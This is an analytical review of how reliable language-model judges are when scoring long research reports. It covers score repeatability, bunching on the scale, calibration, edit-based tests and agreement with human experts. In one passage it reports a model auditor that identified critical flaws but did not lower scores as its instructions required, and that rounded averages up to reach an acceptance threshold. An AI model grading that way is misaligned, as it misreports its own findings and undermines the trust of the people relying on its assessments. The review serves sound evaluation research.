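*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), an early study of repeatability, collected five scores for each text from five models that are now well out of date. Its more lasting result is that consistency and agreement with another grader are separate properties. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4's scores about as well as Mistral 7B did, but was less consistent with itself on most criteria.

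*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for scores out of ten. It had two small OpenAI models score each of 58 answers 50 times. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between runs was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way. The margin for the difference between two single scores is about 1.7 points, so an 8 for one answer and a 9 for another, from one run each, are weak evidence that the second is better. The answers were all good, with averages above 9, which lowers the ICC but doesn't affect the margin in points.

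Repeatability also varies between the qualities being scored. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open models scored the same news summaries three times. Qwen3 and a smaller, distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gave fairly consistent scores for coherence and factual consistency, but their fluency scores were poorly repeatable. An evaluator who checks the repeatability of only one of WebThinker's four criteria therefore can't assume that the others are equally repeatable.

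Tests on long reports are more encouraging, at least for averages. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for deep research systems, reports that four systems ranked in the same order each of the three times a GPT judge evaluated them on 30 tasks. *ViDR* (2026), which introduces a system for reports with images, also found stable scores when a judge graded each sampled report three times.

A judge's average result can stay steady while many individual judgments change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun of Arena-Hard, whose judge compares answers instead of scoring them out of ten, moved the overall result by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out, yet the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. That instability is acceptable for ranking systems but not for choosing between two reports on one question. Rankings can also be unreliable when systems are close.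 *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judgments ten times and found that the remaining uncertainty was small compared with the full spread of models but about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

### Other wording, another judge

Changing a prompt's wording shifts a judge's scores more than it changes how the scores rank the answers, provided that evaluators average repeated scores to reduce noise. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems, 64 times per solution under each of three prompts. The average scores rose or fell with the prompt, but the rank correlations stayed above 0.9. Single comparisons are more sensitive to wording. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent prompts for choosing the better of two answers, and the majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases.

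Judge models differ much more in how harshly they mark than in how well their scores correlate with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a gap equivalent to 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations alone would not have revealed this gap.

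Even a new version of the same model can change the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, or 1.3 points out of ten. A team that updated its judge halfway through a project could mistake the lower scores for a decline in its own system.

### Why so many reports get an 8

Judges tend to use only part of the scale, often 7 to 9. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one to the other. The preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but the rejected answers scored only slightly lower, averaging between 7 and 8 with two of the larger judges. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when a judge sees them alone.

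Bunching increases the share of score variance that comes from noise. Suppose the reports' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and repeated scores for one report have a standard deviation of 0.6. Then 80% of the variance in single scores reflects differences between reports. If bunching reduces the standard deviation of the average scores to 0.4 and the noise stays the same, that share drops to 31%.

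A ten-point scale produces fewer ties than a five-point scale but makes little difference to how well the judges order the answers. Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs on a 1–5 scale and 27.1% on a 1–10 scale. On the longer scale it placed the preferred answer higher more often (61.2% of pairs against 50.1%), but it also got the order wrong more often (11.7% against 7.4%). If a coin toss settles the ties, Llama 3 70B's accuracy is 74.8% on the longer scale and 71.4% on the shorter one. By the same calculation, seven of the 12 judges do better on the ten-point scale and five do worse, mostly by less than a percentage point.

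Judge models differ in where their scores bunch. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* reports that GPT-OSS judges used much of the 1–10 scale for the mathematics solutions, while Qwen3 judges put most of them near 10. In an extreme case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 Thai bar-exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5 on a scale with half points. The written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so reading them one at a time would not have revealed the problem, but a chart of how often the judge used each score would have.

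Another cause is that models favour certain numbers, as Kim and colleagues' tests with unusual ranges show. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, although higher scores were available. On the 0–5 scale it gave full marks in 78.9% of cases, but many items were mathematics and science problems with correct answers, for which full marks are appropriate.

A judge that gives similar scores to different reports can look very repeatable. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which introduces a system for writing literature surveys, compared four judging set-ups and chose its main one partly because that set-up's scores were the most stable. However, a judge that gave every survey an 8 would also have had perfectly stable scores.

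### What each remedy can fix

Describing what each number stands for should reduce both bunching of scores and differences between runs. Lee and colleagues found that longer definitions of a criterion generally made judges more consistent, though not in every case. Kim and colleagues got a large improvement by instructing the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. When mathematics answers were scored on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 64.8% of scores differed from the 0–5 results by more than a tenth of the scale. The instruction cut that share to 3.2%. For Arena-Hard, it cut the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%, presumably because it's much harder to say which chat answers are excellent, a difficulty that also applies to reports.

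The order of the descriptions can also introduce error. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a list of score levels as a multiple-choice question and finds that all six judges it tested favoured certain positions in the list. To counter this, it presents the levels in several balanced orders and combines the results. This changed some rankings and some choices of the best answer, but it didn't always bring the scores closer to human ones.

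**Probability-weighted scores.** Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. An evaluator can use these probabilities instead of a single draw:

S = Σ i · p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability of score i. Suppose a judge's probabilities for 7, 8 and 9 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one report, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. Both would most often get an 8. If the judge drew one score for each report, the two would tie 42% of the time, and the weaker report would score higher 13% of the time. The weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.8 on every run.

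Girrbach and colleagues found that probability weighting matched or beat unweighted ten-point scores for most judges at picking the preferred answer, with gains of up to five percentage points. It failed for Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, which didn't follow the required format. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and a judge that gives its score immediately. If the judge writes an analysis first, the probabilities vary between runs because the analysis does. The weighted score equals the average of infinitely many sampled scores, so weighting doesn't remove any bias in them.

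Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. All three were slightly less accurate at temperature zero than on a typical run with sampling. A majority vote over three runs did better, raising Qwen3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69.8% to 72.3%.

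**Averaging.** To see what averaging can do, it helps to split a score into four parts:

score = q + b + j + e

Here q is the quality that the evaluator wants to measure, b is a bias that all judges share, j is the individual judge's deviation, and e is the noise of a single run. If J judges grade a report K times each, and their deviations are independent, the mean squared error of the average is:

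b² + σ_j²/J + σ_e²/(J·K)

More runs reduce only the last term. More judges reduce the last two, and nothing in the formula reduces b.

In Sunkavalli's essay scores, converted to a ten-point scale, the run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.43 points. The differences between judges, including their disagreements about particular essays, have a standard deviation of 0.88 points. The 12 judges also score the essays lower than the human graders do, coincidentally by an average of 0.88 points.

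| Judges | Runs each | Typical error from judges and runs | Average gap to human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.88 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.49 | −0.88 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.88 |

Four calls to four different judges reduce the error far more than ten calls to one judge, but the last column doesn't change because the judges share that harshness. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they come from websites that correct practice essays. However, all 11 remaining judges also marked English essays lower than two trained raters did, and those raters' average scores were within about 1% of the scale from each other.

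Averaging helps most when a judge's scores are inconsistent. When Lee and colleagues averaged five scores for harmlessness, Llama's correlation with GPT-4 rose from 0.42 to 0.52, while the steadier Mistral's rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. WebThinker's average of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o should likewise remove some of each model's quirks, but not errors that both make for the same reason, such as a lack of information about what a battery bus costs.

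**Calibration against human scores.** Correcting a shared bias requires outside information. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with human scores for a set of essays and subtracted the average difference from the judge's later scores. Using 100 essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000, and using only ten reduced it to 167. The correction removes a judge's general harshness but not its differences from human scores on particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge, wrongly failed 56% of essays before the correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

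## Experiments that change a report and watch the score

An experimenter can test whether a judge's scores reflect what matters by changing one thing about a report and having the judge score both versions. The experimenter doesn't need to know the report's correct score, only whether the change should raise it, lower it or leave it the same.

If an editor deletes the section on chargers from the bus report, its score for comprehensiveness should fall. The score should not change if the editor only turns some paragraphs into bullet points. A judge that always gives the same score would pass only the second test.

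The result depends on how good the edit is. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting judges, specifies for each type of edit how the verdict should respond and how to validate the edited text. Edits can change more than intended. Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler that was not supposed to change their claims. When three people read 46 sentences, a majority thought the claim had changed in 67% of them. The filler included phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. A filter for such phrases cut the share to 11%, but the readers still disagreed so often that the team dropped its length edits from the experiment.

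### Removing and adding a few facts

*Super Research* applied this test to the plain 0–10 prompt described earlier, which asks for scores of a report's breadth and depth without defining what the numbers mean. The experiment used 120 reports, one from each of 12 systems on each of ten tasks. A language model made two edited versions of each report, one with one to three facts removed and one with one to three facts added.

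The comparison was with a metric based on a research graph. For each question in the benchmark, experts and language models compiled a network of facts tied to web pages, insights drawn from those facts, and overall conclusions. To grade a report, a model checks which of these items it contains:

R = 100 × (total weight of the items found) / (total weight of all items)

A fact has a weight of 1, an insight that rests on facts has a weight of 2, and each further level adds 1. A related depth metric measures whether the report's conclusions are connected to facts.

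The plain judge's score moved in the right direction in 14.8% to 22.2% of cases, depending on the quality scored and on whether the editor removed or added facts. The graph metric's score did so in 57.4% to 79.6% of cases. (None of these four percentages is a whole number of reports out of 120. They all fit 54 or 108, so some reports probably dropped out.)

The gap is large, but the design favours the graph metric. The added facts came from the research graph, so the metric checked for exactly what the editor had inserted. The removal test favours it less. The paper describes the removed facts as items in the graph, but the editor's prompt only tells it to cut one to three facts, without specifying which. If the editor cut a fact that wasn't in the graph, there was no reason for the graph score to fall, but the test still counted the lack of a drop as a failure. The editor also had to reproduce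 the rest of a long report unchanged, and any slip could have affected both measures.

Ties also counted as failures, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a coarse but informative judge from one that is useless for this task. A 20% success rate could mean that the judge gave the same score 80% of the time and was right whenever its score changed. It could also mean that the judge tied 60% of the time, and its score moved in the right direction 20% of the time and in the wrong direction 20% of the time, as it would by guessing.

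The same problem affects the graph metric's figures. Its score depends on verdicts about many separate items, so it probably changes more often than the judge's score. A metric whose score always changed, but in a random direction, would be right half the time. The graph metric's weakest result, 57.4%, is only about seven percentage points higher.

### How small a change a ten-point score can show

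Suppose a report makes 200 equally important claims, and a perfect judge scores it out of ten in proportion to the number of claims. Each claim is then worth 10/200, or 0.05. Removing three should lower the score by only 0.15, so a judge that rounds to whole numbers will usually give the same score.

If the unrounded scores are spread evenly, this perfect judge's whole-number score has a 5% chance of changing when the editor removes one point. The chance is 10% for two points and 15% for three, which lower the unrounded score by 0.15. If the editor removes one, two or three points equally often, the score changes in 10% of cases, or in 20% if the scale includes half points.

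The result depends on how many points a report makes. Fan and colleagues counted an average of 109 claim-source pairs per OpenAI report. For a report with 109 points, a perfect judge that uses whole numbers would change its score about 18% of the time. *Super Research* allowed its judge to use decimals, but judges tend to prefer round numbers. The observed rates of 14.8% to 22.2% are therefore about what a perfect judge with a coarse scale might have achieved.

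The experiment doesn't establish whether the judge was good or bad, but it does show that the score is poor at detecting small omissions. Random variation makes small drops even harder to detect. In Yagubyan's tests, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With that much noise, an evaluator would need to grade each version about 130 times before a drop of 0.15 points reached two standard errors.

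The assumption that every point is equally important matters too. A treasurer would need the price of a battery bus far more than the name of its manufacturer, so a good judge should deduct more when the price is missing. An experiment that removed only essential facts would be a fairer test of a ten-point score, because if the score didn't drop, it would be hard to argue that the missing facts were unimportant.

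A longer scale doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had judges score reports one at a time, and the scores clustered on a few numbers, most often 80 and 85. Their test contains 160 pairs of reports that are similar in length and, according to more detailed grading methods, fairly similar in quality. Qwen3 ordered 52.5% of the pairs correctly when it scored each report separately, with ties again counted as errors, and 81% when it saw both reports together. Across the models tested, direct comparison raised accuracy by an average of 24.8 percentage points.

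A developer who wants to know whether a small change improved a report should therefore show the judge both versions, but their order can affect the verdict. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the order, accuracy varied by up to seven percentage points. WebThinker puts five reports in random order, which helps balance out this effect over many questions but not for a single question.

### Changing the judge model

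*Super Research* also tested how much the scores depend on the judge model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B each scored 120 reports with a plain prompt and also did the matching for the more structured metrics. The table shows the standard deviation between models as a percentage of the scale, so lower figures mean closer agreement.

| Variation between judge models | Plain judge | Structured metric |
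|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3.88% | 4.42% |
| Logical consistency | 4.69% | 0.83% |
| Usefulness | 4.37% | 2.05% |
| Objectivity | 7.82% | 1.07% |
| Overall | 3.02% | 1.67% |

The plain judge was slightly steadier than the research graph on coverage, even though it responded to far fewer of the changed facts. The structured metrics did better on everything else. To measure usefulness, for example, a model tries to answer exam questions using only the report, which leaves less to its discretion than asking it for a score. On a ten-point scale, the plain judge's scores vary by about 0.4 points for coverage and 0.8 for objectivity.

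The paper reports a nearly 65-fold increase in variance for objectivity, but the two standard deviations differ by a factor of about seven, which corresponds to a factor of 53 in variance. The advantage for logical consistency may also be smaller than it looks, because the systems' average scores on that metric are all between 11 and 25 out of 100, which leaves little room for variation as a share of the full scale.

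### One fault in an otherwise unchanged report

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of the weaknesses of the *Super Research* experiment. It used 200 pairs of reports that differ only in one short passage, where a language model had introduced a specified fault. Two annotators checked that the altered version contained the fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major fault.

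Some of the faults are serious. In one report, the editor replaced selenate with selenite, a different compound, which made a claim about fertiliser false. In another, it swapped two recommendations for modelling traffic, so that each applied to the wrong situation. Other faults are trivial, such as "admit" instead of "admits", and few human readers would deduct a point from a long report for that.

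A judge succeeded if it scored the original report higher than the edited one, and ties counted as failures. The best of 14 judges, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded in 47.5% of cases when its separate scores for several criteria were averaged. For four of the judges, Wang and colleagues also tried a single overall score, and they repeated both methods, showing the judges only the passage that contained the edit.

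| Original scored higher | Whole report, one score | Whole report, several criteria | Passage, one score | Passage, several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |

All four judges had their lowest success rates when they gave a whole report a single score, which is the closest setup to a holistic ten-point mark. They did better when they saw only the passage. We would expect this from the arithmetic about 200 points, because a fault makes up a much larger part of a paragraph than of a report. Faults may also be harder to find in long texts.

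Naming several criteria also helped every judge. Part of the gain may come from fewer ties, since an average of several scores has finer steps than a single whole number. Naming a criterion such as factual accuracy also directs the judge to errors of that kind.

Even at its best setting, each of these judges missed more than 40% of the faults. Some faults may be very hard to find without the sources. In one pair, the editor swapped two citation numbers, and a judge that can't open the cited pages has little evidence of the swap. Judging passages on their own also has a drawback, because some faults are visible only in context. Wang and colleagues found that judges were better at recognising material that strayed from the question when they saw the whole report.

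A judge can also find a fault without lowering the score enough. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a language model audited scientific papers converted into structured files, some of which contained deliberately added flaws. It identified one type of flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but it didn't lower the relevant score as far as its instructions required. In 17 of 23 files, it also rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper suggests that language models should list their findings and leave the grade to a fixed calculation.

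### Reports that are out of date

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, tested a much larger change than removing a sentence: they made a research system's information outdated. They chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and had the system write three reports on each. One report used information available in December 2025. For the other two, they told the system to work as if the date were January 2025 or January 2024, and removed pages published after that date from its search results.

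They then scored the reports with RACE, which compares a report with a reference, and with their own method, DREAM. To score key information, DREAM uses a model with web search to look up what a good answer should contain and write a list of yes-or-no questions. Another model checks the report against the list.

| Average score | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
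| RACE, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| DREAM, key information | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

RACE's average comprehensiveness score stayed the same when the information was nearly a year old, but fell when it was nearly two years old. DREAM's score fell by almost half for the January 2025 reports and by almost three-quarters for the January 2024 reports.

For example, one of RACE's criteria for the TikTok question is whether the report gives the deadline for TikTok's owner to sell its American business. A report can meet this criterion with a deadline that has passed. DREAM checks whether the report gives the deadline as January 23, 2026, so an outdated report would fail.

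The change in score varied a lot by question, which the average of 50.04 does not show. For the January 2025 reports, comprehensiveness rose on ten questions and fell on ten. On a question about a US Bitcoin reserve, it rose from 48.34 to 79.21. Across the other 19 questions, the average fell from 50.1 to 48.5, so the near-tie across all 20 is partly a coincidence. For the January 2024 reports, the score fell on 16 of the 20 questions.

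Still, a fall on half the questions is no better than chance. On one question, about the current pope and his policies, comprehensiveness rose from 48.29 to 53.80 for the January 2025 report and to 55.75 for the January 2024 report. Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, so neither outdated report could have covered him, and DREAM gave both zero.

Under RACE's formula, an average of 44.81 corresponds to about 81% of the reference's marks, so the January 2024 reports lost about 19% of their marks, not the 10% that the published scores suggest. This is still far less than the 72% fall in DREAM's score.

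DREAM's advantage is partly built in, as in the *Super Research* experiment. Its questions come from current sources, so a report written without those sources was bound to miss many of the questions. The test still seems fair here, because people who ask about a legal deadline want the current one.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested RACE, not a single ten-point score, so their figures don't apply directly to one. A plain prompt for a ten-point score probably does no better, since the judge receives neither task-specific criteria nor a reference report, and the events may be newer than the judge's training data.

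### Bad reasoning and false claims

Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested whether bad reasoning changes the scores. For each of ten questions, such as how a price cut would affect an online shop's sales, they produced a sound report and a flawed one from the same sources. The flawed reports were fluent but contained circular arguments, selective evidence or unsupported causal claims.

RACE's scores for the flawed reports were 9.1% lower on average, and several flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts. DREAM's score for reasoning fell by 40.1%. That score comes from a model with search tools, which generates difficult questions about the report, checks its arguments against outside evidence and deducts points for gaps.

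The two percentages aren't directly comparable, again because of RACE's formula. If a sound report starts at 50, a fall of 9.1% means that the flawed one earned about 17% fewer marks relative to the reference. This adjustment narrows the gap between the percentages but doesn't change which report scores higher. Someone using the scores only to choose the better of two reports would still sometimes have chosen the flawed one. Ten pairs are too few to show how often this would happen in general.

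The researchers' experiment with false claims is less relevant to ten-point scores. They paired 15 true claims with 15 false ones, each supported by a web page, and gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones. The score from FACT, which checks only whether citations support the claims, stayed at about 100%. DREAM searches for other evidence, and its factuality score fell almost in proportion to the increase in false claims.

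This experiment gave the claims directly to the two checking procedures, so it did not test a holistic judge or use complete reports. Many of the false claims are also well-known myths, such as that the Earth is flat or that people use only 10% of their brains. A language model could probably reject these from memory. An incorrect price for an electric bus would be a better test of a judge without sources.

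### Length, formatting and tone

Shi and colleagues list length and writing style among the features that may influence a judge. The effect of length is hard to test because longer answers often do contain more information. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a simple way around this problem: repeat some of an answer's sentences, so that the longer version is certainly worse.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length and completeness separately. Judges chose between an answer and an expanded version that was no better, and between a complete answer and a truncated one. On a measure where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the expanded answer by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the original (−0.12). These four judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so the three with a bias towards length could still recognise missing content.

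Other evidence suggests that length bias is small. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments in which the effect of length was below 0.011. In their own data, the correlation between a sentence's length and its grade was 0.03 to 0.11. These results come from answers or single sentences and may not hold for long reports. Fan and colleagues suspected that their judge penalised the longest reports.

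Judges seem to handle formatting well, at least in short texts. Chen and colleagues had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims and asked again. Human annotators had confirmed which edits changed how much a claim asserted.

| Edit to a claim | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
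| Different level of formality | No | 5.3% |
| Different word order | No | 8.4% |
| Broader quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

Overall, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the meaningful edits.

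The low figures for intensifiers and hedges are the most worrying for research reports. A source might say that a new battery "may" reduce costs, while the report says that it does. A report that overstates its findings gains an advantage if judges fail to notice, even if they don't prefer a confident tone. The experiment used single sentences, so a report that has lost all its hedges might be easier to recognise, but one overstated sentence in a long report is probably harder to spot than the same sentence alone.

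### Invented references

References could mislead a judge because they look like evidence. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented citations or none. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate, or produce false information, more often. The increase was greatest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The models weren't grading reports, but the result suggests that a reference can influence a model even when the cited work doesn't exist.

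Tests of judges often add references along with other changes. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model adds one or two invented studies and academic jargon to a wrong answer and makes the right answer casual and hesitant. This tests whether a judge resists a false appearance of authority, but if the judge chooses the wrong answer, the experimenter can't tell whether the references, the jargon or the right answer's hesitant tone was responsible.

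Liu and colleagues removed all web addresses from long reports, and the accuracy of language-model judges barely changed. The addresses evidently didn't interfere with the judging, but the test doesn't show that the judges would detect bad ones. Many of the benchmark's correct answers come from RACE, which removes citations before scoring, so a judge could do well without considering references at all.

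Liu and colleagues also examined 52 cases in which at least two of three widely used judges chose the wrong report. In about 33 cases, the judges based their choice on features that the detailed grading criteria didn't cover. In about four, they treated good organisation, length or formatting as good content. In another four, they failed to detect or penalise missing or invented references, often because the report contained precise figures. In about four, they made the opposite mistake and penalised true statements as invented, because their information was out of date or they got the facts wrong.

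## Comparisons of judge scores with human readers

An experimenter who edits a report knows which version should score higher, but not how much the difference matters to someone who uses the report. To find out, researchers compare the scores of language-model judges with those of human readers. Published agreement ranges from 31% to 84%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers asked people to do and which reports people read.

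### People and judges who grade separately

The most informative design has people and a judge grade the same reports independently. *Deep FinResearch Bench* did this with investment reports on eight randomly chosen large American companies. It collected one report on each company from each of the OpenAI, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity research systems. Eight experts graded the reports' comprehensiveness, coherence, assumptions and analytical depth as poor, fair, good or excellent, with at least two experts grading each report. The experts and the three judges, all models from 2025, used the same guidance.

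| Judge | Pairwise agreement with experts | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.15 |

GPT-5's result is good but doesn't hold for the other two models, so a team that changes its judge needs to compare the new judge's scores with human readers' scores, even if it keeps the same prompt.

Gemini's result depends heavily on the statistic. It trails GPT-5 by 26 percentage points on pairwise agreement but by only 0.09 on rank correlation. On Perplexity's reports, its pairwise agreement is lower than GPT-5's, but its rank correlation is slightly higher (0.59 against 0.56). Ties probably explain much of this, since a four-grade scale produces many of them and the two statistics treat them differently. Sonnet 4 had 0% agreement on Perplexity's reports and no correlation figure, as would be expected if it gave them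 all the same grade, because correlation is undefined for a constant score.

The sample is small. Every agreement figure for a single system is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 comparisons per system and 80 in total. If so, the 95% margin on GPT-5's figure is about nine points either way, or more if the same reports appear in several comparisons. The developers also chose GPT-5 as their main judge because of this result, and choosing the best of three judges on a small sample biases its figure slightly upward.

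The judges had much more guidance than WebThinker's prompt gives. Each quality had its own prompt, with criteria and examples for every grade and rules for adjusting the grade. For example, a report drops to "fair" for depth if it only lists assumptions and has no quantified sensitivity analysis. The developers avoided a scale from 1 to 10 because they expected both people and models to grade more consistently on a coarser one. Their result is therefore good evidence for detailed prompts with four grades, but only weak evidence for a plain ten-point score.

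The experts' agreement also supports the judge only on the qualities they graded. In the main results, GPT-5 gave Gemini's reports the highest average quality score of the four systems (2.31 out of 4), while OpenAI's tied for last (2.02). In a separate check, the cited sources supported 86.0% of the claims in OpenAI's reports but only 69.6% of those in Gemini's.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's ratings of 30 reports, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of 11 doctoral students in computer science. The study was testing a set of safety checks for research systems, which by default ran on OpenAI's o4-mini.

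| Average score out of 5 | Judge | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.97 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 4.73 | 4.48 |
| Depth | 4.52 | 3.96 |
| Breadth | 4.43 | 3.88 |
| Credibility | 3.73 | 3.33 |
| Overall | 4.48 | 4.04 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is reasonably aligned with people, though it gives slightly higher scores. The judge's and students' average scores do put the five qualities in the same order. But the averages can't show whether the judge and the students gave high scores to the same reports, because shuffling the judge's scores among the reports would leave every number in the table unchanged.

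The judge's generosity matters when reports have to meet a threshold. Overall, its scores are higher than the students' by 11% of the range, which is equivalent to one point on a scale from 1 to 10 and about as large as the standard deviation of the students' scores (0.45). If a team accepted only reports with an average of at least 4, and the scores followed a bell curve, about 54% of the reports would pass with the students' scores and about 87% with the judge's.

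The same students also rated 30 references. Their scores differed most from the judge's on timeliness, where the judge averaged 4.15 and the students 3.40. Some references had no visible date, so the students couldn't easily tell how recent they were. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judge could infer the age of a reference from its training and from hints in the text. That may be right, but a judge that scored undated pages as recent by default would produce the same high average.

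### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Disagreement among experts limits how often a judge can agree with them, so researchers often also report the experts' agreement with one another. Hwang and colleagues collected these figures from several benchmarks, including ResearchQA and OpenScholar, which test answers to scientific questions.

| Pairwise agreement | Systems compared | Between experts | Judge with experts |
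|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| Hwang and colleagues' own study | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |

RACE provides the strongest support for using judges among these comparisons, because it agrees with the experts more often than they agree with one another. This is possible because two experts can disagree when either one makes an error, but a good judge makes few errors, so its disagreements with an expert come mainly from the expert's errors.

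Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 68.4% gives a p of about 0.80. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a single expert 80% of the time, so the ceiling is 80% and not 68%. A judge that picks the better report with probability q agrees with an expert at this rate:

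q·p + (1 − q)·(1 − p)

RACE's 71.3% then gives a q of about 0.85, which would make it slightly better than a single expert at picking the better report.

The 0.85 is a rough estimate. Du and colleagues used 50 questions with four reports each, or 300 pairs, so the margin of error on the 71.3% is at least five points either way. The calculation also assumes that they compared the judge with one expert at a time. A judge of the same quality would get a higher figure against the experts' average opinion, which is less noisy.

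The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. If the experts and the judge all overrate polished prose, they will agree on the wrong report, and the formula will count this as skill. And if two experts disagree because one wants a broad overview and the other wants careful sourcing, neither has made an error, and perhaps neither report is better.

RACE uses task-specific criteria and a reference report, which a plain ten-point prompt lacks. Its success shows that a model can rank reports about as well as an expert when it has both.

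### Tuning a prompt on the test reports

Researchers can also use human scores to improve a judge's prompt, but those scores are then less useful for testing the judge. Fan and colleagues adjusted their prompts to fit three experts' scores for 120 reports from Qwen's research system, then measured how far GPT-4o's scores were from the experts' averages on the same reports. The difference averaged 0.72 points for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, both on a scale from 0 to 4. For factuality, it averaged 0.29 on a scale with a range of 2.

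These figures are probably too favourable, because a prompt can fit a particular set of reports partly by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a prompt, each with a true average error of 0.80 points, and the error measured on any one set of reports varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the versions vary independently, the best of the 20 will show an error of about 0.71 on that set, but about 0.80 on new reports.

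Real versions of a prompt share many errors, which makes this effect smaller. But a team that reads the disagreements and rewrites the prompt to remove them can fit the reports far more closely than by picking versions at random. The usual safeguard is to tune the prompt on some reports and test it on others.

Even with this advantage, the error for quality is 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is larger than the gap between the best and worst systems in the paper's main results, which scored 3.54 and 2.93 for overall quality. This error matters less for averages over 100 reports than for a single score.

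An average error is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts' scores varied. If the experts had given half the reports a 3 and the other half a 4, a judge that gave every report 3.5 would have an average error of only 0.5. All 120 reports came from the same system, so the experts' scores may well have been close together.

Fan and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using reports that had not been used to tune the judge's prompt, although the questions were the same. They generated three new reports for each of the 120 questions, using different language models, and asked experts to rank them. The judge's rankings matched the experts' in 61.11% of cases.

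How good this is depends on what they counted. They describe the measure as exact-match accuracy between rankings, but no whole number of matches out of 120 gives 61.11%. It corresponds to 220 out of 360, and there are at least three ways to get 360 cases:

| What the 360 cases might be | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|
| Pairs of reports | 50% |
| Places in the rankings | 33% |
| Whole rankings by three separate experts | 17% |

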